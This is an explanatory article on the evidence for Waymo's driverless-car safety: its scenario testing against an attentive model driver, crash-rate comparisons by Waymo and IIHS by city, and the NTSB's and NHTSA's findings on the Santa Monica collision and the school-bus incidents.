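*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the scenario tests that Waymo ran before it started driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. In every scenario, another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and the car has to avoid a collision, which Waymo calls the responder role. The tests don't cover conflicts that the car starts or failures of its own equipment, such as a broken sensor. Waymo examines both of those by other methods.

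To list scenarios, engineers combine types of road user, starting and ending positions, maneuvers, road features and traffic signals. They drop combinations that can't occur in the conditions the cars are designed to drive in or can't lead to a conflict. They check the list against police crash records, videos of crashes and near misses, and recordings from Waymo's cars. For most scenarios, drivers act out a safe version on a closed track while the car's sensors record it. Engineers can then change the other vehicles' positions or speeds in simulation to create an emergency. If acting out a scenario would be too dangerous or impractical, they generate it entirely by computer.

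For San Francisco, the engineers started with scenarios from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and looked for differences between the two places. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians were about 50 times as common in San Francisco, so the engineers added scenarios in which someone suddenly breaks away from a crowd. In another new scenario, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

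The engineers avoid filling the test with scenarios that the model driver always or never survives, because these can't distinguish a good response from a poor one. To check the difficulty, they vary the model driver's response time. If this doesn't measurably change how often the model driver collides in a group of scenarios, they add scenarios to that group.

The scenarios therefore have no reference distribution, and the share that end in a collision doesn't estimate how often the car will crash on the road. But engineers test every version of the software on the same scenarios, so they can compare versions directly. That would be harder with adaptive stress testing, which searches for different scenarios for each version.

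### The attentive driver

Waymo's model represents a sober driver who is watching the conflict when it begins. Waymo calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its response time follows a straight line, which researchers fitted to the behavior of real drivers who had their eyes on the road:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. As an invented example, suppose the intercept is 0.4 seconds and the slope is 0.8. If another car takes one second to swerve into the lane, the model driver responds after 1.2 seconds. With an intercept of 0.2 seconds, the model driver would respond after 1.0 seconds, and at 30 miles an hour would travel 2.7 meters less before responding.

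Waymo makes the test stricter by lowering the intercept, which is similar to choosing a faster percentile of human drivers. It uses a lower intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles, partly because severe injuries are more likely. Kusano and colleagues write that Waymo keeps tightening these standards, so the 2022 results don't show what its current cars have to achieve.

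No real driver always meets this standard, because everyone sometimes looks away from the road to adjust the controls or reach for something. The simulation also tests braking, swerving left and swerving right for the model driver and keeps whichever gives the best outcome, whereas a person has to choose before knowing which will work.

Kusano and colleagues argue that the standard is demanding, citing an earlier study by some of the same researchers that reconstructed real fatal crashes and put the model driver in the responder's place. The model driver prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. Waymo reports that its own software avoided 82% of collisions as the responder in reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler. The two percentages aren't comparable, because hitting something at a lower speed reduces the injury risk without avoiding the collision.

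*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic model driver, built at Delft University of Technology and Waymo. The model driver keeps to its current plan until enough surprise has built up, then compares a limited number of new plans. The model also includes a 0.2-second delay for moving a foot between the pedals. The researchers tuned it on conflicts with a braking car ahead and with an oncoming car that crosses into the lane. With the same settings, it also closely reproduced how people in a driving simulator reacted to a car that failed to yield at an intersection. Testers who used this kind of model driver in a scenario test wouldn't need to pick the best maneuver in hindsight.

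### Why Waymo judges groups of scenarios

Waymo sorts its scenarios into 35 groups by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. It also combines them into two broad groups, one for vehicles and one for pedestrians and cyclists. To pass, the car must do at least as well as the model driver in every group, both in the number of collisions and in the number likely to cause serious injury. For example, a collision with a pedestrian counts as serious if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5% for a child or 10% for an adult.

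A single average over all scenarios could hide poor performance around pedestrians behind good performance around cars. Requiring the car to match the model driver in every scenario would be impractical, partly because the model driver has hindsight. Judging the car on groups of scenarios is a compromise, although a group's result can still hide a weakness in a few of its scenarios.

The evaluation for San Francisco and Phoenix contained over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with pedestrians or cyclists. The car passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't report how it compared with the model driver in each group, so readers can't tell whether it was barely as good or much better.

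A count of collisions can also mislead. In one group of tests where pedestrians crossed in front of the car, the new software had more collisions than the previous version, even though it braked earlier and harder. The previous version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Waymo considered the new behavior more cautious and left it unchanged because the car still met the standard.

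The engineers also checked whether the scenarios covered what happens on real roads. When a test driver takes over from the software, a simulation can show what the car would have done otherwise. The engineers reviewed 419 collisions from such simulations in which the car was the responder. No existing scenario covered 106 of them (25%). In 46 of these 106, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in an unexpected way. The engineers added the missing scenarios, but they would need a new set of road events to estimate how many were still missing.

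### Crash rates on the same roads

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver. According to Waymo (2026), they were in 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. By the end of June, the distance had reached 271.3 million miles and the reduction was 95%.

These percentages are based on very few crashes. Waymo estimates that by June its cars had been in 55 fewer serious crashes than people would have been over the same distance. If that is a 95% reduction, people would have had about 58 crashes and Waymo's cars had only about three. At 95% confidence, three crashes are consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance. Even 8.8 would be an 85% reduction, so chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference.

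The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo counted 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 it would have expected from human drivers. It counted 88 injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another, compared with an expected 169. A driverless car can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over whether the driver behind hits it.

The human drivers in this comparison include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so they are an easier standard to beat than the attentive driver in the scenario tests. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

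### Unreported crashes and minor contacts

Dividing reported crashes by miles driven would give an unfair comparison. Until June 2025, US rules required robotaxi companies to report any physical contact, however slight. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. People fail to report about half of all crashes to the police, and about a third of crashes that cause injuries.

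Waymo corrects for unreported crashes by raising the human rate of injury crashes. If people fail to report 32% of these crashes, the true number is 1/0.68, or 1.47, times the reported number. With this correction, people have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo's cars have 0.67, a reduction of 82%. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to serious-injury or airbag crashes.

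The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, removed robotaxi crashes that people wouldn't have reported, rather than adding unreported human crashes (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). It started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. It then dropped incidents on private property, incidents while a person was driving, events that weren't really crashes, and two incidents with no usable description. This left 736 crashes across several companies.

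The three researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They ignored damage to the cars' expensive sensors, which even a light bump can break. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars in driverless operation. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that mode, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for people.

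The result depends heavily on which contacts are included. The first and last rows of this table show the same calculation with other counts from the study.

| Waymo's driverless crashes | Number | Per million miles | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, including minor contacts | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Police-reportable: "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Police-reportable: "yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

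Teoh and colleagues included the "maybe" cases to be conservative, and they acknowledge that the judgments are subjective. But the judgments fit the limited information in the reports about police involvement. Across all the companies, police are mentioned in the reports for 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

The study also found 81% fewer injury crashes. Part of that reduction comes from Waymo cars having no occupants to injure, since 31 of the 64 were empty. Empty cars can't explain the whole reduction, because people outside them can still be hurt. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and Waymo's airbags deploy even when the car is empty.

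### Differences between cities

The IIHS study found a large reduction in Phoenix and Los Angeles, a smaller one in San Francisco and none in Austin.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
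| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure is almost no evidence of how well the cars drive there, because one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there.

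The San Francisco comparison is harder to interpret because Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, while the human figures cover the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own analysis gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Without the correction for unreported crashes, its rate for human drivers in San Francisco would be about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. Part of this gap may come from differences in years and methods. If the streets where Waymo drives are more dangerous than the wider area, the IIHS study understates the cars' advantage in San Francisco.

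The overall result doesn't depend much on how the researchers combined the cities. If people had driven as many miles as Waymo in each city and crashed at that city's human rate, they would have had about 192 crashes in total. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Other companies don't publish how many miles their cars drive without a human driver, so researchers can't calculate their crash rates. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Reading every crash description will also become impractical as fleets grow.

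### Deaths and new cities

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. At that rate, people would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo had about three serious crashes, a count that includes any fatal ones. If none of the three was fatal, that would be strong evidence of a lower death rate, since there would be only about a 0.2% chance of no fatal crashes at the human rate. The evidence would be weak if all three were fatal, because the chance of three or fewer at that rate is about 15%.

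Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that figure applies only if there were no deaths. Waymo also drove those miles with many versions of its software, so a good overall record doesn't prove that the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones.

A good safety record in one city is only indirect evidence about safety in another. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in their first 5.4 million miles, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing none. The evidence is much stronger for crashes causing any injury, of which Waymo's cars had 86% fewer in Atlanta than expected for human drivers. None of the cities in Waymo's analysis gets much snow, so the record provides no evidence about driving in snow. The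 comparisons also exclude freeways.

### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gave its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of a car in a line of traffic and ran into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo car was traveling at 17 miles an hour, where the limit was 25, and braked before it hit her. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to a hospital.

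A child suddenly appearing from between vehicles is a typical case for Waymo's scenario tests, which measure how well the car responds once the child is visible. Safety also depends on the car's speed before that moment. A car that takes 0.6 seconds to react and then slows by 8 meters per second every second needs about 8 meters to stop from 17 miles an hour, but only about 4 meters from 10 miles an hour. After a Waymo car collided with a student, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is examining whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had not determined a probable cause when it published preliminary findings in March 2026.

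### Driving past school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. Texas officials said Waymo's cars had illegally passed such buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and the company's recall in December 2025, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In the recall, Waymo updated the software of 3,067 vehicles.

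NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

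Five human drivers also made the mistake of passing the same bus. But few human drivers would stop correctly, as the driverless car did, and then leave because someone in another state told them to.

A crash-rate comparison would count these incidents only if the car hit something. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports about two dozen incidents by January, none involving a collision. The 2022 scenario tests weren't designed to find such mistakes either, because a stopped bus isn't making a sudden, surprising move and the tests give little weight to situations the model driver would easily handle. Kusano and colleagues rely on other methods, such as hazard analysis and simulated driving, to find failures in situations that are easy for people.

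In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars. The agency hasn't yet decided whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

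Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The number of violations isn't enough to test that claim. Investigators would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered, and how often each failed to stop.
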